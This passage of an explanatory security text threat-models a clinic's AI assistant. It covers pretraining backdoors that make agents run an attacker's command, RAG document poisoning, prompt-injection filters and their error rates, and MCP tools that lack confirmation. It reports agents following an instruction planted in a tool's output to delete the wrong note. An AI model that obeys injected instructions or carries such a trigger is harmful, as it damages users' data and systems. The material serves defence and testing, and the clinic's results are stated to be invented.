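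### Follow-up work in 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's command. When 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary-looking trigger, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. With a rarer trigger, planted in material that the agent read, the figures were 10.5% and 2.1%.

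These results show that later clean training does not reliably remove a backdoor, but they involved far more than 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues equate 0.0005% of the data with 2,500 documents, so 0.1% is roughly 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rarer trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single run and is higher than the 0.8% they got with 20 times as many poisoned documents, so chance plays a large part. The figure of 250 documents is best read as enough to implant one simple behaviour, not as a threshold for backdoors in general.

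It is also risky to combine the 250 documents with the 0.13% from the study of web comments, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Dividing 250 by 0.13% suggests that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated software could manage. With the dose in the agent experiment, the same calculation gives nearly 400 million pages.

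The evidence on model size is mixed. In the agent experiment, larger models kept the backdoor better. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models to favour one company over a rival, with no trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A general preference may be easier to train away than a reaction to a specific trigger, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

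Poisoning can also make a model worse at everything, and in that case the share of bad data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a fraction ε of its training tokens is corrupt. The relative rise, Δ, followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

If the exponent a were 1, halving the corrupt share would halve the damage, and if a were 2, it would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth training objective normally makes a exactly 2. In their experiments, however, a was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training, so a team can't safely predict the damage to a large model from one small trial. More clean data helps against this kind of poisoning because it lowers the corrupt share, ε, but it would do little against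 a backdoor.

### Stored training data

An attacker who can write to the folder that holds the training data can alter it directly, without planting documents on the web and hoping they pass the filters. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a manifest, a list of every data source with its version, origin, hashes, token counts and processing steps. The manifest should also cover the data for fine-tuning and validation. The proportions in which a team mixes its sources need the same protection, because an attacker could change the model by raising the share of forum text, without editing any documents.

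To test the store, an analyst recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and tries to add a file from an account that should not have write access. A typical finding is that 30 files are missing from the manifest, or that a former employee's account can still write to the store. Matching hashes show only that the files have not changed since someone created the manifest, so a file poisoned before then will also match.

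### Framework code and its dependencies

Training and serving software depends on packages that third parties maintain. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 52 open-source language models. The models used 482 Python packages, including 94 from Python's standard library, and the researchers collected 890 known vulnerabilities in the packages.

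Denial of service was the most common type of vulnerability, with 262 cases (29.4%). The paper's conclusion gives 32.5%, which does not match its own count. Most of the denial-of-service flaws had medium or low severity, and only one was critical. Only 29 flaws let an attacker run any code, but nine of those were critical.

TensorFlow (a machine-learning framework), Django (for websites) and Ansible (for configuring servers) account for 632 of the 890 flaws, so the mix of flaws reflects these packages more than it reflects language models. A team that uses none of them can expect fewer flaws and a different mix.

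Of the 33 models with dependency files, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the models' code used the faulty part of a package, so the figure measures possible exposure. Requiring one exact version of a package did not solve the problem, as 19.8% of those entries named a vulnerable version, compared with 28.5% of entries that allowed a range of versions.

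Comparing installed versions with advisories may miss flaws that are already in the code, because half the flaws had existed for more than 56.2 months before anyone disclosed them. Only nine of the 52 projects had merged any fix related to a vulnerability, although half of the updates that did happen came within 11 days of the repaired package's release.

Two other weaknesses won't necessarily appear in an advisory. The first is dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches a public package because it has the same name as the intended one. Google's *Risks* describes an attacker using this against a nightly test version of PyTorch, where the public package ran a malicious program. The second is a backdoor in the code that defines a model's structure, which Google warns can survive even if a team retrains all the weights. To guard against both, a team can install only packages whose hashes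 it has recorded, and read any custom code that comes with a model.

### Why loading a model file can run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of these instructions can import a function and call it. This lets the format save almost any Python object, including a model, but it also lets whoever creates the file choose which functions run on the computer that opens it. Those functions run while the file loads, before anyone prompts the model.

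SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, prevents this by storing only the weights, with no instructions for calling functions. The model's structure has to come from code elsewhere, which is another reason to read that code.

Pickle is still common. In March 2025, about 44.9% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face contained pickle models. Many also offered the same model in the safe format, so a team could believe it was using the safe version while its software loaded the pickle version.

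A restricted loader is the next best protection. It opens pickle files but allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch's version blocked at least one model in 219 (15.4%) of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues checked. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that their models will load. The researchers built a loader that creates a separate list for each library from its source code. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones.

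### What file scanners miss

Scanners are the most widely deployed protection for pickle files, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), and Hugging Face runs several. Many check for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so they can miss a file that uses an unlisted function or reaches a listed one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues made one test file of each kind, and both got past two leading scanners.

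*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) compared three open-source scanners on groups of synthetic files, 70 known to be malicious and 65 known to be harmless.

| Scanner | Groups with a verdict (of 135) | Malicious groups detected (of 70) | Harmless groups flagged (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 | 60 |
| ModelScan | 67 | 22 | 0 |
| Fickling | 110 | 60 | 50 |

ModelScan gave no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious groups. It was right every time it did give one, so its accuracy alone would look perfect. But a team that let a file through whenever the scanner reported no threat would have loaded all 48, so an unfinished scan should count as a failure.

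ModelAudit flagged every malicious group but also nearly every harmless one. Lan and colleagues note that these warnings had some basis, because the files did contain features that could run code. But staff who see the warning on almost every file will probably learn to ignore it. Running all three scanners together detected no more malicious groups than ModelAudit alone and removed none of its false alarms. Because the files were synthetic, the percentages don't predict how the scanners would perform on a public hub.

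A simpler policy is to accept only SafeTensors files and require a justification for each exception. An analyst can then load the exceptions on an isolated machine and watch for attempts to connect to the internet or open files other than the model's own, since loading a model's weights requires neither. This test won't catch code that acts only under particular conditions.

### Why a backdoor in the weights is hard to find

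A SafeTensors file can pass all these checks and still contain a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model's weights. In ordinary software, a reviewer might find a line of code that specifies what happens when a certain word appears, but a model's learned behaviour is spread over a very large number of weights, none of which means anything by itself. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that someone could alter a few weights with little visible effect, but that further changes might suddenly affect the model's behaviour a great deal.

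Testing the model's answers can reveal a backdoor only if the tester happens to use the trigger. If the trigger were five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 3 × 10^23 possibilities. Without the trigger, a poisoned model can look normal in ordinary tests. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after their first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On requests without the trigger, the finished agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples.

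Even a tester who guessed the rarer trigger could easily have concluded that the model was clean after trying it on a few prompts. On about nine out of ten prompts with that trigger, the largest agent never produced the command in 32 tries.

A matching hash or signature rules out later tampering but not poisoned training data, because the developer would have unknowingly signed the affected weights. An honest assessor might therefore report only that the hash matches the developer's, that tests found no backdoor, and that the source of the training data is unknown.

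### The inference server

The inference server loads the model file, so any flaw in the loading code is also a flaw in the server. The 2025 PyTorch flaw, for example, affected even the restricted loading that teams believed to be safe. The update that fixed it also made restricted loading the default.

Google describes reports of several critical flaws in TorchServe, widely used software for serving PyTorch models, that let attackers run code remotely. Google also describes a case in which models on Hugging Face ran on shared machines, and researchers found that a malicious model could tamper with any other. In such a case, the serving software may work as intended, and the weakness is insufficient separation between models from different owners.

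Overload, which the student STRIDE teams often missed, needs its own test. Google warns about "sponge examples", inputs that an attacker designs to use as much time and energy as possible. An analyst can send very long prompts, or many at once, and record when other users stop getting answers.

The analyst should also find out which machines can reach the server, whether it requires a password, and what its account is allowed to do. For example, the analyst might find that any computer on the office network can send prompts to the server and that the server's account can overwrite the model file. An intruder on that network could then use or overload the model, and one who takes over the server could replace the model file.

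Monitoring can catch some of what these tests miss. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which framework functions a model uses during training and validation, then raising an alarm if the running system departs from that pattern. This could expose a model file that opens a network connection, but not a model that recommends the wrong dose, because producing a bad answer takes the same calculations as producing a good one.

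### Flaws to patch and behaviour to retrain

A flaw in code has a definite repair. A programmer changes the faulty lines, users install the new version, and a test can confirm that the old attack no longer works. Vulnerable packages, unsafe loading and most flaws in inference servers can be fixed this way. So can backdoors in the code that defines a model's structure, which a programmer can delete even though retraining won't remove them.

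Learned behaviour can't be fixed by changing a faulty line of code, but a team can go back to weights from before the poisoning and retrain without the bad data, or switch to a different model. Further training on clean data costs less and may weaken a backdoor, but the agent experiment shows that it can also fail, and a team that doesn't know the trigger can't reliably check whether the backdoor is gone.

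The remaining option is to limit the damage from outside the model. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because the attacker's command has to appear at that point whatever the trigger was. They suggest giving the agent few permissions, allowing only approved commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These controls suit a team that didn't train its model. Google assigns data poisoning to model creators alone, but it also affects teams that use their weights.

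### The clinic's model, letters and server

The clinic can now examine its language model, fine-tuning data and inference server (components 3, 4 and 5). The results below are invented.

| Component | Check | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Which file does the server load? | The folder has a SafeTensors file and an older pickle copy, and the server loads the pickle copy | Load the SafeTensors file and delete the other |
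| Language model | Does the download match the hub's hash? | Yes, but nobody recorded a hash after fine-tuning | Record and sign a hash for the fine-tuned file |
| Language model | Where did the original training data come from? | The developer says only "public web data" | Write down the assumption and check every tool call |
| Fine-tuning data | Who can add letters? | All 40 members of staff | Give write access to two people |
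| Fine-tuning data | Does every letter have a known author? | Twelve do not | Remove them and fine-tune again from the original download |
| Inference server | Which version of PyTorch does it use? | 2.5.1 | Update it |
| Inference server | What can its account change? | It can overwrite the model folder | Make the folder read-only for that account |

The experiments on fine-tuning suggest that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data, so the clinic should fine-tune again even though it has thousands of good letters and only twelve suspect ones. It has to start from the original download because the current weights already reflect the suspect letters. A clinic that had kept only the fine-tuned file would need to download the model again, and the hub might no longer offer the same version.

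The clinic should also compare the original and fine-tuned models on the same few hundred questions and have a clinician read the answers that differ. If the fine-tuned model consistently gives a higher dose for some drug, the clinic should check the letters first. The comparison can reveal a broad change like this, but probably not one that depends on a trigger.

The document loader's embedding model file could also run code when it is loaded, so the clinic should check the file's format and hash on the same day.

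## Examining the retrieval, prompt and tool components

While the clinic's assistant runs, it passes text from patients, other hospitals and tools through its components to a model whose output can trigger actions. The analyst can follow that text, starting with the program that takes in documents.

| Component | What it takes on trust | Typical weakness | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
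| Document loader | Files from outside | Hidden text gets in | White text on a white page reaches the index |
| Retrieval index | The loader's passages | Planted passages, lost access rights | A receptionist's search returns a note meant for doctors |
| Prompt assembly | The model's ability to tell information from instructions | Prompt injection | The model obeyed a test instruction in 6 of 50 runs |
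| Filters | The resemblance of new attacks to old ones | Misses and false alarms | The filter stops one harmless task in five |
| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations | Instructions that persist | A planted note changes an answer a week later |
| Tools | Calls from the orchestrator | Excessive permissions | The tool will write to any address |
| Tool servers | Anyone who can connect | Missing authentication | The server runs a tool for a caller with no password |

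### How a document reaches the prompt

Suppose another hospital emails the clinic a referral letter. Its text reaches the model in seven steps:

1. The loader extracts the text from the file. This can include text that a human reader would not see.
2. The loader cuts the text into passages, each perhaps a few paragraphs long.
3. The embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, or vector of numbers.
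4. The index stores the vector with the passage and any labels, such as the sender and who may read it.
5. When a receptionist makes a request, the same embedding model turns the request into a vector.
6. The index compares the two kinds of vector and returns the passages that score highest, often the top five.
7. The orchestrator copies those passages into the prompt.

A common score for step 6 is cosine similarity, where q is the request's vector and p is the passage's:

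similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the request is (0.8, 0.6), a passage about blood tests is (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about parking is (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the denominator is 1. The blood-test passage scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the parking passage scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Comparing a request with every passage would be slow in a large index, so retrieval systems usually search for approximate nearest neighbours, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *SoK* describes.

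A high retrieval score shows only that a passage resembles the request, not that it is true or that its author is trustworthy. An attacker who can guess what staff will ask can write a passage that scores highly. To affect the system's output, a planted document must get past the loader, rank near the top for some request, and then influence the model's answer.

### Testing for planted documents

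An analyst can add a harmless marked document to a copy of the index, ask related questions, and count separately how often the document is retrieved and how often it changes the answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also measures these separately. It measures retrieval as the share of questions for which at least one planted document is among the top results. It counts an attack as successful only if the model adopts the planted claim and had not made it without the planted document.

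Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested planted passages on 100 questions from each of two public collections, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The system retrieved five passages per question, and the main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored each response in two ways, by searching its text for the attacker's chosen answer and by having a second language model judge whether the response endorsed that answer. The table gives the results with one planted passage.

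| Defence | HotpotQA, contains target | HotpotQA, endorses target | Natural Questions, contains target | Natural Questions, endorses target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| Warning in the prompt about unreliable evidence | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

Measured by text search, TrustRAG had no net effect on HotpotQA, because it removed the target from 20 answers and added it to 20 others. When Dahal and Xiong read all 40, they found that 14 of the 20 new attack "successes" mentioned the target while doubting or rejecting it. A clinic that tested its assistant with a text search alone could therefore discard a defence that works. The warning in the prompt made results worse by both measures, which is a good reason to test such a warning before relying on it.

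Attacks succeed more often when more passages are planted. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, 96 of 100 undefended answers contained the target, and TrustRAG reduced this to 32. Another defence looked for suspicious retrieval scores and withheld the answer when it found them. It stopped 59 of 60 answers containing the target when there was one planted passage, but none when there were five, probably because too few genuine passages were left for comparison. The questions were general knowledge and the model was small, so these results can't be used to predict how often an attack on a clinic's assistant would succeed.

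Checking a document's source can work better than checking its content. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that accepted only documents on a manifest. Recall of the 360 planted documents fell from 0.969 to zero. As with training data, this does not catch a hostile document already on the manifest. The full defence also checked each answer against its evidence and withheld those it could not confirm. All the attacks failed, but the system withheld answers to 76% of queries.

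### Where access rights disappear

A file system usually records who may open each document, but a passage extracted from the document loses that record unless the loader copies it. Even if the passages are labelled correctly, the index may run searches with the permissions of the orchestrator's account, which can read everything. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that returns part of a restricted salary file because nothing checked the user's permissions against the file's access list.

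To test for this, the analyst puts a distinctive sentence in a restricted document and searches for it from an account that should not have access to that document. The same paper recommends logging the user, query and document for each retrieval, so that a program can later check them against the access list.

The database is the best place for the permission check. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of retrieval defences, cites an experiment in which database rules on who could read each row cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. These rules depend on correct labels, and some defences fail when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong, according to the survey. Filters that infer confidentiality from meaning are less reliable, and one caught only 74.35% of the relevant cases when users left out the name of the project.

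An analyst also has to check who can read the index directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication, and that someone with a passage's vector can reconstruct most of its text. Deleting the text and keeping the vectors would therefore not make the clinic's index anonymous.

### Prompt assembly and memory

Headings or markers around the retrieved passages may help the model distinguish them from the developer's instructions, but the model can still follow any instructions they contain. The fix may belong in the model or in the surrounding software, depending on the case.

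A test needs many runs because the same prompt can produce different outputs. The analyst can put a harmless instruction in a letter, such as to end the answer with a particular word, and count how often the model follows it. Varying the instruction's wording and its position in the letter matters more than repeating one version hundreds of times. The analyst should also read a few complete prompts as the orchestrator sends them. These prompts may contain passwords, internal addresses or whole records when the task needed only a date.

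Some assistants also keep a memory, which stores notes from earlier conversations for the orchestrator to add to later prompts. An instruction in a letter ordinarily affects only the requests that retrieve the letter, but if the assistant saves it as a note, it can affect unrelated requests even after someone deletes the letter. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list writable memory as a route to hijacked goals and lasting backdoors. To test for this, an analyst can plant a harmless note in one session, then start new sessions as the same user and as a different one. If the note appears for the second user, the system is also mixing users' data. The clinic's assistant keeps nothing between conversations.

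### How filters fail

A filter may apply a fixed rule, such as rejecting any entry that is not a valid CWE number, so an analyst can work out exactly what it will let through. Most prompt-injection filters are instead small models trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. They score each new text and block it if the score is above a threshold. Their protection is probabilistic because testers cannot list every hostile text that would score below the threshold and can only estimate how many would.

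Two error rates describe such a filter:

- The false-alarm rate is the number of harmless texts it blocks divided by the number of harmless texts.
- The miss rate is the number of hostile texts it passes divided by the number of hostile texts.

Lowering a filter's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) criticises the usual practice of reporting one combined score, because that score can hide how often a filter blocks harmless requests.

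*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured false alarms and missed attacks for fifteen filters. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for simulated office, travel and banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, with no attack present, so every alarm was false. He then added known attacks and measured how many each filter caught with its threshold set to give 1% false alarms. He did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code. The table shows six of the filters. The first two columns of figures use each filter's default threshold, and the others use the 1% threshold.

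| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
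| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A team that chose its filter by BIPIA results would pick PIGuard, which missed nearly all the AgentDojo attacks. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Liu's BIPIA test used none of the attacks in those inputs, but its attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between them and its training data. Its developers had trained it on text that looked like tool output.

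A single false alarm is enough to stop a task, so the risk grows with each output. The AgentDojo tasks had about 3.5 outputs each. If ProtectAI v2 had an independent 30.1% chance of flagging each output, it would stop 1 − 0.699^3.5 ≈ 71% of tasks, close to the 69.1% that Liu measured. PIGuard falsely flagged a message that said only that a password had been updated.

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the clinic's filter checks 10,000 passages in a month and 10 are hostile. With a 1% false-alarm rate and 82% of attacks caught, staff would see about 100 false alarms and 8 real attacks. An attacker can also keep rewording an attack. If each version had an independent 18% chance of getting past the filter, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of ten got through. Liu tested only fixed, published attacks and regards his detection rates as upper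 bounds, because an attacker who studied a particular filter would evade it more often.

Filters also have trouble with long documents. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine filters on paper reviews, résumés, emails and code. Two filters flagged every review, résumé and email, and two flagged none. Prompt Guard 2, which rarely raised false alarms on Liu's short tool outputs, flagged 95% of the harmless emails. The clinic should therefore test a filter on its own letters and tool outputs before buying it, and count how many harmless tasks the filter blocks.

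### Tool permissions and approval

A tool has excessive permissions if it can do more than its job requires. Google's *Controls* recommends giving an agent the fewest tools and privileges it needs and adjusting them to the user's request. An analyst can list what the job requires, then call the tool directly with its credentials to try something outside the list. Testing through the model could miss excessive permissions because the model might decline to make a request that the tool would accept.

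Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which an application requests a list of tools from a server and then calls them. The server can run on another company's machine or on the user's own. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account, so a tool for reading one folder may be able to read all the user's files. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a method that infers from a tool's description and settings which files it should access, then runs it among decoy credentials to check whether it accesses any others.

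A person's approval can limit the harm from a tool that needs dangerous permissions. MCP's specification says a person should be able to deny tool calls, but it does not require either the server or the host (the application that runs the model) to ask for approval. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the code of both servers and hosts. They classed tools as destructive if they can delete data, send messages, move money or run any command. From 1,000 repositories in the official registry, they estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Of 41 popular open-source hosts and software kits, 32 have no approval step by default. Some server authors wrote that they expected the host to ask.

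Yao and colleagues then asked agents to delete one note while a tool's output contained an instruction to delete another. Four of five inexpensive models deleted the wrong note in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. Some tools required the call to include a setting confirming the deletion, but the models usually supplied it themselves. Such a setting does not protect against a model that is following an attacker's instructions.

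If every host asked for approval unless a tool declared itself harmless, destructive calls would run unapproved in 5.4% of tool and host pairs, down from 74.9%, at least for the tools that the researchers' software had flagged. But users would also have to approve calls to non-destructive tools in 82.4% of pairs, up from 19.9%, and people who see too many requests may stop reading them.

### Misleading descriptions and missing authentication

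A tool's description can omit a danger as well as hide an instruction. The remaining 5.4% in the approval calculation are destructive tools labelled as read-only or non-destructive. Accurate descriptions often omit security information too. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found such information in only 7% of their descriptions.

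An analyst should compare each tool's description with its code or observed behaviour, then save a hash of the approved description so that the host can stop if the description changes. These checks do not solve the underlying problem that MCP sends data and instructions to the model through the same channel. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) argues that this limits the security that even a well-written server can provide.

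Testing for missing authentication is simpler. The analyst connects from another machine without credentials, asks for the list of tools and tries a harmless one. *Exposed by Design* reports 68 vulnerabilities in the 414 servers audited live, including SQL injection, in which input becomes part of a database command. Of the confirmed servers, 41.6% disappeared within three days.

A useful finding names the vulnerable component, the mistake and the change that would correct it. For example, *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* describes CVE-2025-68145, a path traversal flaw in a server that did not fully resolve a file's path when checking it. The fix is to resolve the path first and then check that the file's real location is inside the permitted folder.

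### A census of MCP servers

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. He obtained code for 14,353 of them and used a scanner to search it for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. To measure the scanner's errors, he checked 294 of its findings by hand and judged 56% to be real. He then multiplied the rate for each type of weakness by the share of that type's findings he had judged real.

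| Weakness | Servers flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper authentication | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Dependency with no fixed or verified version | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Fetches outside addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Over-broad authority | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Passes on a caller's credentials | 0.68% | 0.54% |
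| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | 0% | Not applicable |

The scanner flagged a high-severity weakness in 11.1% of servers, or about 7.6% after correction. The corrected figure for command injection is one-sixth of the scanner's. One person did all the labelling, and the scanner read at most 40 files per repository. It could not recognise disguised instructions, so the zero in the last row means only that obvious ones are very rare in the registry.

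The rate of missing authentication is far below the 91.8% in *Exposed by Design* because the studies counted different things. Kraishan looked for risky settings in the code of all kinds of servers, including those that run only on a user's machine. The live audit covered only internet-facing servers and checked whether they used OAuth. The low figure for over-broad authority does not contradict Yao and colleagues, since a scanner can't tell from code alone how much access a task requires.

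Servers also change after people approve them. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination without changing their identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but a user would receive no warning of a malicious one. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show when a tool's behaviour changes. A server's GitHub star count was a poor guide to its safety.

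### Agent skills

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. A language model read each skill's files, and the researchers also ran skills in an isolated environment. Half of the skills showed signs that they could run system commands, 31% that they could send data over the network, and 13% that they could reach credentials. A useful skill may need these capabilities, so having them is not in itself a flaw.

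Users can't learn much about these capabilities from what the skills declare. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. In at least one major agent, listing a tool lets the skill use it without asking for approval, but doesn't stop the skill from using other tools. An analyst should therefore read the scripts as well as the instructions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found that the odds of a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high in skills with scripts as in those without.

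People still need to review automated warnings. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the instruction files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75%, but most of the highest-scoring skills were legitimate security tools, whose instructions naturally mention commands and passwords.

### The clinic's orchestrator, documents and tools

The clinic examines its orchestrator, document loader, retrieval index, patient-record interface and message-sending tool (components 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9) on a test copy with invented patients. The results below are also invented.

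| Component | Check | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Does the model obey a harmless instruction in a letter? | In 6 of 50 runs | Mark outside text in the prompt and check every tool call |
| Orchestrator | Does it check a tool call before running it? | No | Reject calls about any patient other than the one in the request |
| Document loader | Does hidden text reach the index? | Yes, from a PDF | Discard text that the page does not display |
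| Document loader | Does it accept letters from unknown senders? | Yes | Hold them until a member of staff approves them |
| Retrieval index | Can a receptionist find a note meant for doctors? | Yes, the passages have no access labels | Copy the labels and apply them in the database |
| Retrieval index | How often does a marked test letter appear in the top five? | For 9 of 20 questions about dosage | Search only approved guidelines for such questions |
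| Patient-record interface | What can its account do? | Read and edit every record | Make it read-only and apply the user's own permissions |
| Message-sending tool | Will it write to an address that is not in the patient's record? | Yes | Allow only addresses in the record and ask the user to approve each message |
| Message-sending tool | Does it accept calls without a password? | No | None needed |

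The approval screen should show the recipient and the full message, because a receptionist who sees only "Send reminder?" can't tell whether the text contains another patient's results. The orchestrator has to display the screen and wait for the receptionist's answer. If the model could report that the receptionist had agreed, the check would have the same flaw as the confirmations in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

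After the repairs, the clinic repeats the tests. If the model follows the letter's instructions in none of 50 new runs, the true rate for that test could still be as high as about 6%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The address rule is easier to verify because a programmer can read the few lines of code that compare the recipient with the record and test unusual cases, such as a patient with no email address.

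## Deciding which component a vulnerability belongs to

A flaw can start in one component, do its damage in another and be easiest to repair in a third. In the clinic's tests, a malicious instruction entered through the document loader, the model followed it, and the orchestrator ran the resulting tool call without checking it. The analyst has to name the component that needs repair. If the analyst reports only "prompt injection", the clinic's developer may wait for a better model while the model's supplier blames the clinic's software.

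### Introduced, exposed and mitigated

The three markings on Google's risk map help separate these places. "Introduced" marks the components where systems, processes or people could bring in the risk, "exposed" marks those where somebody could recognise or encounter it, and "mitigated" marks those where an organisation can reduce or remove it. The table shows the markings for data poisoning and for "rogue actions", Google's name for unintended actions that a model's output triggers through a tool.

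| Marking | Data poisoning | Rogue actions |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Before a team collects the data, during processing or training, or in storage | Where a team connects agents or plugins to the system |
| Exposed | In data filtering, in training and evaluation, or in the model's behaviour | In the application, when the model's output triggers the action |
| Mitigated | Data cleaning, access controls and integrity checks, early in development | Checks on the model's output, minimal permissions for tools, human oversight |

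Data poisoning may first show up as a wrong dose in one of the model's answers. If the clinic recorded this as a vulnerability in the model, the IT contractor might replace the model file while all 40 members of staff could still add letters to the fine-tuning folder. Google attributes rogue actions to the model's connection to its tools, since a model with no tools can only write bad text.

The markings describe general risks, so several components can share the same risk. For example, Google's mitigations for the disclosure of sensitive data include removing the data before training, testing the model for leaks and filtering the output. In a large company, these tasks could fall to three teams, each with a reason to leave the work to the others. For a particular flaw, the analyst has to narrow down the components it could belong to.

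Some of the causes Google gives are also too vague to act on. For example, Google says insecure output is inherent in models because they are non-deterministic, meaning that the same prompt can produce different outputs. But a deterministic model could also produce harmful output, so non-determinism better explains why such flaws are hard to test for than why they exist.

### Does the exploit need the model to act?

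Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, propose classifying a flaw by whether the attack needs a language model to act. If it does, they call the flaw an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability. If it doesn't, but the flaw is in LLM-related software, they call it an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability.

They contrast two flaws that both let an attacker run code. One, CVE-2024-11394, is in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for language models. The library can run an attacker's code while loading a specially made model file, without the model receiving a prompt or producing any output. Like the PyTorch flaw, it comes from deserializing untrusted data, a weakness that security researchers had studied long before language models existed.

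CVE-2023-29374 is in LangChain's LLMMathChain, which prompts a model to turn a maths question into code and then runs the code. An attacker words the question so that the model writes malicious code. A model that resisted such questions would make this attack harder but would not stop the malicious model file.

The test shows how an attack works, but not who should repair the flaw. In both examples, a programmer can fix the code around the model, either the code that loads the file or the code that runs the model's output. An analyst who assigned every LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability to the model would send the LangChain report to the wrong people.

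### The 41 vulnerabilities that needed the model

Ma and colleagues searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components listed on huntr and found 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five researchers independently traced how each attack worked, then discussed their disagreements.

The researchers judged 2,772 of the vulnerabilities to be unrelated to language models, probably in part because huntr's list also includes general computing frameworks. The other 116 were made up of 75 LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities and 41 that required the model to act. They left doubtful cases out of the 41, so the true number may be slightly higher.

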